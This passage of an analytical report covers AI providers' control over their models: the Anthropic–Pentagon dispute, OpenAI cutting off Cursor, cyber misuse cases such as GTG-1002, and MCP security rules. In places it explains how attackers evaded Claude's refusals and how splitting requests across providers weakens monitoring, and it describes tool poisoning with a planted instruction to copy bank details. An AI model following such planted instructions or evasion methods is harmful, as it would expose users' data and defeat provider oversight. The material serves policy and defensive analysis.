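On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s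 Case Next?*, 2026) thinks one is likely here because the court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile the exclusion applies, though its scope is unclear. It does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government. It covers products that contractors use "as part of the performance" of a federal contract, and National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or third-party software with Claude built in. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it would need to apply the ban broadly.

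Interchangeable models make this kind of ban easier to obey but make compliance harder to certify. A contractor that builds its own agents can remove Claude in its router's settings and check its logs to see which model answered each request. A contractor that buys finished software may not know which model the software uses in a given week, and neither does the official who asked for the certificate.

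### Who took the work

The Pentagon had other vendors. In July 2025 it had signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. By 1 May 2026, 59 days after Hegseth's determination, it had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic, which says it was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks, was not among them.

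The eight companies presumably accepted some version of the "any lawful use" clause, since the January memorandum required it in every AI contract, but that doesn't tell us how their models behave. A company could sign the clause, keep its trained refusals, and loosen them only when the Pentagon complained, much as Anthropic did for the CDC. It could also have negotiated side letters or technical limits. Hegseth said the others had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he said it to put pressure on Anthropic during a negotiation, so it is weak evidence of what they later signed.

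Replacing Claude also took time. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days, and Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that it was odd to call the company a threat to national security while requiring it to keep supplying its product for up to six months. CNBC reported that the military used Claude in its operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's summary of the coverage. Contractors had to rebuild internal tools and pipelines around other models rather than just change a model name. The Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos suggests that officials did not regard every Claude model as replaceable.

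The usage policy held insofar as Anthropic never sold Claude for the two prohibited uses, but Anthropic cannot control whether the Pentagon pursues either of them with another company's model. Amodei's reasons were partly about the whole industry, since the company had said that no current frontier model is reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If he is right about that, the policy moved the risk to another supplier without reducing it. Supporters of the refusal could answer that it led to a public argument and a court record, which quietly signing would not have done. That is true, but the benefit is hard to weigh against the risk from autonomous weapons.

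Refusing did not ruin Anthropic. It told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But public use of Claude surged during the dispute, Harris and Cho report, and the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the only two prohibitions that Lin says were still in dispute. The same refusal would have hurt a smaller provider that depended on one big customer far more.

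### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is an editor in which programmers use AI models to write and change code. It sells access to models from several companies, so its users depend on Cursor's contracts with those companies. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. Elon Musk's SpaceX also owns xAI, which trains the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

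On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed ending access on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it cannot be confident that SpaceX will use its technology within its terms of service, because Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI cancelled within the limited window that the Cursor contract allowed after a change of ownership. It kept existing models available for the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but would not supply future ones, starting with Astra, its next flagship.

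OpenAI doesn't accuse Cursor of misusing anything. It praises the team and describes nearly four years of working together. Its complaint is about the new owner and what might happen. OpenAI's approach to large partners helps explain this, since it signs custom contracts with them to secure compliance and "safety at scale". When a company resells a model to many programmers, the provider can't judge each of them and relies on the reseller to prevent misuse. A new owner changes whom the provider has to trust, even if the software and its users stay the same.

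The eleven-week notice suggests that OpenAI was more worried about future models than present ones. A provider that thought a customer was doing serious harm with its models would be unlikely to leave them running that long. OpenAI's own explanation supports this reading, because it ties the decision to the company's accountability for how people use Astra.

OpenAI's decision hurt Cursor less than it would have a few months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5 together in July, on every Cursor plan. Musk, whose company sells the model, called it as good as Anthropic's Opus models. Cursor therefore had an in-house model before the notice arrived, and programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could choose another from the menu. How much Cursor stood to lose depends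 on the share of its users' requests that went to OpenAI, which neither OpenAI nor The Next Web gives.

OpenAI's notice also doesn't cover programmers who hold their own OpenAI accounts. Where an editor accepts a user's own key, the programmer is OpenAI's customer and the editor just sends the request, so ending the contract with the editor's owner doesn't end that relationship. To prevent this use, OpenAI would have to recognise and block requests from the editor, or restrict its use in every customer's terms. Programmers who lose the models inside Cursor can also use them in another editor, so the models remained for sale to nearly everyone who worked with Cursor.

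### Europe's rules for customers who leave

European law addresses some kinds of dependence on a supplier, but not this one. Since September 2025, the cloud switching rules in the EU's Data Act have let customers leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the move. The rules define the services they cover broadly, but The Next Web reports that nobody has ruled on whether they cover access to an AI model through an API.

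Even if it does, the rules would not have helped here, because they address lock-in. They are meant to stop providers from making it slow or expensive to leave, so a provider's duties start when the customer decides to go. Suppose a programmer in Lyon uses OpenAI's models through Cursor. If she leaves Cursor, or Cursor leaves OpenAI, the party leaving might be protected by the switching rules. But if OpenAI leaves Cursor, neither she nor Cursor has exercised a right to switch. Her only protection is the notice period in the two American companies' contract, which she has never seen.

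A law obliging providers to keep supplying their models would prevent such cutoffs, but it would also weaken safety, because providers need the power to cut customers off to enforce their usage policies. If a regulator could order a provider to continue, a customer under suspicion would ask for such an order. A legal minimum notice period, with an exception for serious misuse, would protect the programmer in Lyon and leave most of that power intact. It wouldn't have changed much in this case, because OpenAI gave more than two months' notice, but it would matter for customers on standard terms with little or no notice. The EU is ordering some dominant platforms to open up to rival assistants, but those orders don't require the assistants' providers to stay.

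### State power and competition as explanations

The Pentagon dispute in particular is easier to explain by the government's powers, which no private customer has, than by interchangeable models weakening providers. The government ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and told contractors to do the same. Harris and Cho add that in June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later.

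But the Pentagon's response had separate parts. It could drop Anthropic and still have AI models because other companies' models were good enough, but it needed the law to keep its contractors from using Claude. A heating company that disliked a usage policy could also switch providers, without a press conference or a lawsuit. Customers probably do this often, but those cases leave no record, so the dispute we can study in detail is the one where the customer went much further than it had to.

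The existence of other suppliers also seems to have affected which power the government chose. Hegseth had threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it. If the government had had no other source for a model it considered vital, it would have had strong reasons to compel the company. With alternatives, it could more easily exclude it. This is only an inference from the order of events, and the military's continued use of Claude counts somewhat against it, since that suggests the alternatives weren't yet as good as Hegseth had implied.

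OpenAI had an obvious business reason not to supply its best model to Cursor, which a rival now owned. Its stated reason is also credible, given the two breaches it cites, and a company trying to hurt a competitor would probably not have offered the longest notice available. Both motives could be at work. For the question of control, the motive makes little difference, because the same contract clause lets a provider drop an untrustworthy customer or a competitor, and outsiders have no good way of telling which motive a provider acted on.

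It is also unclear how much open standards contributed to either case. They make switching easier, but rival companies supply the next-best model even without a shared protocol. The Pentagon's 180 days and its contractors' rebuilt pipelines suggest that switching was still difficult there, and that competition between model companies mattered more than standards. Cursor could switch easily, but mainly because its makers had built the editor to offer many companies' models, and neither OpenAI's notice nor the coverage attributes that ease to a shared standard.

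A code editor with several suppliers can replace the OpenAI models it already had with others of about the same quality, but it cannot replace a new model that is well ahead of the rest. The grace period in OpenAI's notice did not cover new models, so Cursor would never get Astra.

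## Cyber misuse: what a provider can see and what it can withhold

OpenAI kept Astra from Cursor because it didn't trust the new owner. Providers also restrict models because of what the models can do, most of all when a model can help someone break into computer systems. They monitor how customers use such a model, ban those who use it to attack others, and reserve its strongest functions for customers they have vetted. How well either measure works depends on how soon an attacker can get a comparable model elsewhere.

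### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of a provider catching an attacker dates from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

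Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this share from the timing, number and pattern of the requests, which came several per second at the busiest times. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, such as going from reconnaissance to a break-in. The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

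Claude's trained refusals didn't stop the campaign. The attackers lied about who they were, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company then improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

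Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outsiders doubted parts of this account, above all the figure for autonomy. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

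The request for logs is fair. The percentage is Anthropic's reading of its own records, and the company published no addresses or file signatures that other defenders could have looked for in theirs. Its September 2026 threat report does include such indicators for several groups. LeCun's charge is harder to support from the document, which makes no proposal about open models. The exact percentage matters little for the question of control. Anthropic could detect the campaign because so much of it passed through its own service, whether the model did 90% of the work or half of it.

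### What each provider would see if attackers split the work

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. The attackers owned the rest of the system, including the harness that tracked each attack between sessions and the MCP servers that connected Claude to its tools. No registry owner or outside tool company stood between the model and the victims. Claude also kept running records that let one human operator hand over to another, and a different model could presumably have worked from them.

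A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a provider loses when it sees only part of the traffic. Suppose it gives each request a suspicion score. Ordinary customers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a careful attacker's scores average 0.2. One request tells the provider almost nothing, but over n requests the attacker's average stands above the ordinary level by

z = 0.2 × √n

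standard errors, the unit for how far chance alone usually moves an average. After 900 requests z is 6, and chance would put an innocent account that high about once in a billion. If the attacker spreads the 900 requests evenly over four providers, each sees 225 and z falls to 3. About one innocent account in 740 scores that high by chance, so a provider with a million accounts of this size would have some 1,350 innocent ones to investigate.

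With the alarm set at 3, each provider would flag the attacker about half the time. The chance that at least one of the four would flag the attacker is about 94%, but that flag would be one among more than a thousand. If that provider then banned the attacker, the other three would still be available.

These numbers are invented, and real requests are not independent. Some steps in an attack are also much stronger evidence of misuse than others, so a provider that receives those steps has a better chance of detecting the attack than in this calculation. Splitting the work also hurts the attackers, because models do worse on long tasks when they can't build on their own earlier reasoning. If the four companies pooled their records and knew which accounts belonged together, z would be 6 again.

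### Attackers who already use several models

Some attackers already divide their work between models. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as increasingly common among the actors OpenAI had banned. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to work on phishing automation that it wanted to run on DeepSeek's model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had recently flagged. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

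A provider sees only the misuse that involves its own service, so its reports probably understate how much occurs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions that China's strategy for online "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally, where OpenAI would not see the work. The two campaigns in the report nevertheless used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't tell why.

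Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is its latest evidence and covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest case of mixing models is a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using agents that compared findings from different models. The campaign breached at least 14 of 42 targets and ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to a provider.

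Stolen keys are arguably a bigger problem for account monitoring than a split between providers. The attacker's requests arrive under a real customer's name, mixed with that customer's ordinary traffic, and blocking the key also cuts off the customer. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group took an AI vendor's keys for several providers in one theft, which gave it access to more than one company's models.

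Anthropic calls these selected cases notable rather than typical, so they don't show how many attackers use several models. But they make it hard to assume that an attacker will stay with one provider long enough for a pattern to build up.

### How companies share what they find

After GTG-1002, Anthropic notified the authorities and industry partners, and it says it did the same in later cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disrupted a campaign of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, and to government information-sharing channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It also worked with outside services that had carried some of the traffic.

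In these examples the companies share findings and patterns of behaviour. A shared list of banned customers would go further and make a ban a much heavier penalty, but it would need a reliable way to identify people. Account names go out of date quickly, while a record of how an attacker behaves stays useful for longer. Anthropic attributed one network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese AI company Moonshot. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in campaigns to copy its models.

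A common list would also make mistakes more serious. If one company wrongly banned a security researcher, the researcher would lose access to every good model at once, and a business with a stolen key might be listed because of the thief's requests. Customers would need a way to appeal, and the companies would have to agree on who hears the appeals.

Public reports are also slow to appear. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the campaign, and OpenAI published its post on the July campaign at the end of September. Private warnings may travel much faster, but by the time a public report appears, the attackers have had weeks to open accounts elsewhere. Information can also come from outside the industry. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project, who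 had been watching the radio station the operation used.

### Who gets the strongest cyber models

Monitoring starts after a customer has the model. Restricted release lets the provider check the customer first.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. In expert-led testing, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, and restricted it to security teams it had vetted. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes the model as built to keep that research in scope.

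Twelve days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary paying customers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests, and the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* is therefore only partly right to conclude that comparable capabilities are now on open sale and that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders.

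The ability is still in the model, though. In OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary customers' access to this ability therefore depends on the safeguards. In early tests, the new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits in response and acknowledges that they obstruct some legitimate vulnerability research.

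Anthropic has been stricter with its Mythos models. Amodei said the company planned a wide release for February 2026 but held it back for four months to build safeguards, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Meanwhile, Project Glasswing gave access to organisations that secure critical software. The US government also has a say in who gets access. In June, Anthropic restored some organisations' access after getting US permission, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

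In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older scheme for vetting security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, each of which includes Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), gives the conditions:

- Defense Access covers defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individual researchers can apply.
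- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's systems to test them. Only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access is the highest level, with the fewest blocks and the strictest checks on identity and security.

Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data. Members with Defense Access must also switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Many attackers use stolen keys, so these changes may do as much good as the identity check. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, but in this programme it can best observe the customers who have the most dangerous functions.

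The vetted group is not small, and it includes ordinary companies. For example, the security team at Interact Software, which makes internal websites for businesses, has Defense Access, according to the company's press release *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). Large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter classifiers.

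Vetting would have made GTG-1002's cover story harder to maintain, since Anthropic would have asked for evidence to support it. But vetting can establish who customers are more easily than what they intend. One operator in a Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic banned had previously interned at a security company. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period its report covers. This is encouraging, but Mythos had few users, and attackers who expect a refusal may not try.

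### How far behind open-weight models are

Withholding a model works only while attackers lack an equally capable one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long open-weight models take to match closed ones by comparing the release dates of models with about the same scores. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts this gap at four to eight months for capabilities in general, based on external data.

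AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

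The overall lag is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them and they contain no defenders. It also warns against applying the result to other skills or to future models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and whether open models can repeat them cannot be predicted from the earlier lag.

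If the lag had held, an open model equal to Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. The Decoder reported that AISI and its US counterpart found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading US models. The gap between the best open and closed models may therefore have widened, although the comparison was with the leading models at the time and doesn't show how far Kimi K3 is behind those of April.

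Copying can shorten the delay. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, and Amodei worries that the copy may acquire the dangerous skills without the safeguards. This is one reason providers hide their models' reasoning. OKdiario describes an OpenAI experiment in which a student model learned from either a teacher model's exact reasoning or the summaries that users see. The exact reasoning usually gave better results at first, but after further training the advantage remained only at the highest computing budget. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow copying without preventing it.

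Switching to a rival closed model can be even quicker than switching to an open one. According to Anthropic, as quoted by Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos discovered had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. Each of the others had been found by at least one competing model. However, the providers of those models also have classifiers and bans, which nobody can impose on a model running on the attacker's computer.

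### What defenders can do with the delay

The delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help. Some participants in Anthropic's early-access programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. But the participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

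Finding flaws is probably no longer the slowest part of securing software. Anthropic expects verification to become the bottleneck and advises managers to assign more staff to it. Suppose a company finds 1,000 real flaws and can check and repair 120 a month. It will have fixed 480 after four months and 840 after seven. Repairing the worst flaws first can reduce risk faster than these totals suggest, but customers still have to install the updates.

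New models also find bugs that earlier ones missed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that each round of testing with Claude left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Defenders who have fixed everything the previous model could find still have to search again with the next one, ideally before attackers get it.

A provider's controls over its own model protect much less once a comparable open-weight model is available. An attacker can download the open model, remove its trained refusals and run it where no company can see the requests or close an account. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Cost is no great obstacle either, since one long attempt in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek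 V4-Pro.

At that point the restrictions mostly affect people who would have followed the rules anyway. There is a good argument for relaxing them on older models as open models catch up, while keeping them on new models that are still ahead. The repairs defenders made during the delay remain useful, because attackers can't use an open model to exploit a flaw that has already been fixed.

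## Safety rules in the Model Context Protocol and the body that maintains them

An attacker who runs an open-weight model doesn't depend on a model provider, but their agent still needs tools, which agents increasingly reach through MCP. A rule in the protocol applies to whichever model the operator uses, so it would still apply if the operator switched models to get around a usage policy. How much protection this gives depends on the protocol's exact wording. The current version, the fifth, dates from 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

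The maintainers write their requirements with capitalised keywords that internet engineers have used since the 1990s. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY leaves the choice open. The words have these meanings only in capitals. The firmest sentences about consent are in lower case, so they formally count as advice even though they are worded as duties. Under the July 2026 draft of the protocol's introduction, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with "must" in lower case. The previous version also put user consent in lower case (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

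### Finding a tool and reading its description

When the repair agent looks for a free slot, each MCP server MUST answer the harness's listing request with the tools currently available to that client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list may depend on the caller's permissions but MUST NOT vary from one connection to the next. A server that showed harmless tools to an inspector and different ones to a customer with the same permissions would break this rule, though the inspector might never find out.

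The model relies on tools' descriptions to choose among them. The server may add annotations, which are structured hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it can delete data or only read it.

Attackers can exploit these descriptions through tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or output. TheNote's *The state of MCP security in 2026* lists it among the main remaining risks, along with prompt injection, the wider practice of planting instructions in anything a model reads. For example, the description of the slot search might end by telling the model to copy the tenant's bank details into a "notes" field. The tenant sees only a chat window, not this instruction. If the model complies, the harness sends the details to the server as an ordinary input. Changing the model may change how often the attack works, but the poisoned text stays in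 the catalogue, where the next model will read it.

Clients MUST treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers say the same of descriptions generally, but only as lower-case advice, although the description is usually the part that reaches the model. Each operator decides which servers to trust. A tool definition has no signature field, so it doesn't prove who wrote it. A server that supports change notices SHOULD send one to subscribed clients when its tools change, but the rules for tools don't require the client to ask for approval again. Developers can choose to have the client save each description and compare it with the next one it receives.

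### Approving the call

A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call the model has chosen to make. The maintainers also recommend that applications show which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and display the inputs before sending them. Displaying the inputs would let a person spot the bank details in the poisoned search, but only if they read the notes field.

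One argument against making approval a MUST is that approving every call takes too much time and attention. If a company's agents make 200 tool calls a day and a clerk spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 50 minutes a day. Few people would read the 180th call as carefully as the first, so a rule that covered every call would probably lead to habitual clicking. If only one call in ten changes anything, such as a booking or a payment, approving just those takes five minutes, but a rule limited to sensitive calls would need a definition of "sensitive" that works for boilers, bank transfers and databases.

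A MUST would also be hard to check. The host handles approval before it sends any message, so the server receives the same call whether or not a person saw it. The server can ask for confirmation itself, but the answer comes through the harness, which an operator can usually program to accept every time.

When a call is repeated with the answer attached, the server may carry out the request twice. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, the property that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. A carelessly written booking server could therefore send two engineers for one booking.

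### Authorising the caller

Authorisation controls what a server lets the caller do, which is separate from whether the user approves. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes it OPTIONAL. Servers that support it over the web SHOULD follow the standard's scheme. Servers that run as a program on the user's own computer SHOULD NOT, and instead get their credentials from that computer's settings. Under the rules for tools, servers MUST "implement proper access controls", but each developer decides what counts as proper.

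The scheme uses OAuth, the system that lets people connect one online service to another without handing over a password. For the repair agent it works as follows:

1. The harness calls the booking server without a token. The server refuses with a 401 ("unauthorised") response, which includes the address of a file about the server.
2. From that file the harness learns which authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, handles this booking server. It opens that service's page in a browser.
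3. A clerk at the property company logs in and approves particular scopes, such as reading the calendar.
4. The authorisation server returns a code, which the harness exchanges for an access token.
5. The harness repeats the call with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request as well.

Most of the rules inside the scheme are MUSTs. The harness has to name the server that the token is for, and that server has to reject any token meant for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass a customer's token on to the next service, which requires a separate token. Without these rules, a dishonest server could collect its customers' tokens and use them elsewhere. If the clerk approved only reading the calendar, the server can answer a booking attempt with a 403 ("forbidden") error that names the missing scope, and the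 harness can then ask the clerk to approve it.

The saboteur's forty false bookings would pass all of these checks, because the saboteur logs in, approves the booking scope and receives a valid token. A thief with a stolen token also looks like the real customer. Authorisation servers SHOULD therefore issue short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen token but do not prevent the theft.

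### Sending the call and reading the result

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires web requests to carry headers that name the protocol version and the call's method and tool. A server's developer can also mark individual inputs for copying into headers. The Agentic AI Foundation gives region, tenant, environment and priority as examples of inputs that a gateway could then use to route or rate-limit calls. The property company's gateway might allow every slot search, hold each booking for a clerk, and cap bookings at five an hour for each building. A gateway has to open the message itself to filter on an unmarked input.

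A gateway that reads only headers relies on the server to check that they match the message body. Without that check, a faulty or hostile client could label a booking as a search. A server that reads the body MUST compare it with the headers and reject a mismatch. Older versions of the protocol had no such comparison, and gateways that enforce policy SHOULD reject calls that use those versions. Tools on the same machine as the harness can run without web requests, in which case their calls have no headers and don't pass through a network gateway.

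None of the required fields names the model. Clients SHOULD give their own name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this information and that developers should not base security decisions on it. If the operator switches models between calls, the server can't detect the change from the protocol.

The server MUST sanitise a tool's result before returning it, but the maintainers do not define what sanitising involves. The client SHOULD check the result before the model reads it, which is only a recommendation. This is the wrong way round for tool poisoning, because the binding duty falls on the party that may be hostile. The client also SHOULD log its tool use for audit, so a record of what an agent did is recommended but not required.

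### How authorisation became stricter

The first version of MCP had no authorisation rules. The maintainers added them in March 2025, and in June they required clients to name the server each token was for and to find the authorisation server through the file that the MCP server publishes. Before June, according to Descope, which sells login software, clients could fall back on default addresses. Model Context Protocol (2025) kept the file mandatory in November.

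The July 2026 version changed how an authorisation server identifies an unfamiliar client. Under the June 2025 version, clients and authorisation servers SHOULD support automatic registration, in which the client signs itself up, as Glama's copy of that version shows. The maintainers have deprecated this method, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The preferred replacement is a document that the client's developer publishes on the web. The document's address serves as the client's identifier, and an authorisation server MAY accept only documents from domains it trusts. These documents don't stop one program on a user's computer from posing as another, so authorisation servers SHOULD show an extra warning when the client exists only on the user's machine.

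The new version also deals with mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorisation server tricks a client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Clients MUST now check the sender's identity whenever the response includes it. Authorisation servers SHOULD include it, and the maintainers expect to make this a MUST in a later version. Clients also MUST NOT reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

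The rules have become stricter in every version since 2025, but they apply only to developers who choose to adopt them. WorkOS (2026) reports that many implementations still omit the token's destination and the server's check of it, more than a year after including the destination became mandatory. WorkOS sells login software, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap, but its report is easy to believe because nobody withdraws anything from a server that ignores a mandatory rule.

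### Whether the 2026 version leaves more to implementers

Until July 2026, an MCP server could recognise a client by a session number and remember what had happened in the session. The new version replaces sessions with self-contained requests and with identifiers, called handles, that the client passes back. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, argues that this simplified the infrastructure but not the security. Akamai, which sells network protection, worries that workflows could be hijacked. A job that pauses for approval now depends on identifiers that pass through the client, and somebody who obtains one might resume another customer's job.

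The maintainers answer that a handle is only a name and gives its holder no rights. They advise servers with logins to check on every call that the caller has permission to use the handle. A server without logins can rely only on the handle, so it should use long random handles that expire. All of this is guidance for tool designers rather than part of the binding rules, which supports the vendors' complaint. But session numbers needed protecting too, and a developer who has to design a handle may at least notice that it needs a permission check.

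The deprecation of sampling, which lets a server use the host's model, matters more for control. The Italian software company noze points out in *MCP 2026-07-28* that with sampling, a server's developer needs no API key, no contract with a provider and no money for tokens. Developers who follow the maintainers' advice will now arrange and pay for a model themselves. Under sampling, a server's request goes through the operator's host and the operator's provider, and either can decline it. Without it, the booking server may run the tenant's text through any model its developer chooses, where neither the host nor the provider can see it. Servers could always do this, but the maintainers now recommend it. Under their new policy, sampling stays in the protocol for at least twelve months after its deprecation.

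### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard from Google that the Linux Foundation now hosts, covers agents that hand tasks to each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and its address. The publisher can sign the card with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's owner signed the card and that nobody has altered it since.

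Signing could also protect MCP tool definitions. If the booking server's developer had signed the slot search's description, a client could detect the extra line about bank details, unless the developer had added it. A signature identifies who wrote a description but doesn't guarantee that it is true. Signatures are also optional in A2A, so an agent that accepts only signed cards will have fewer partners.

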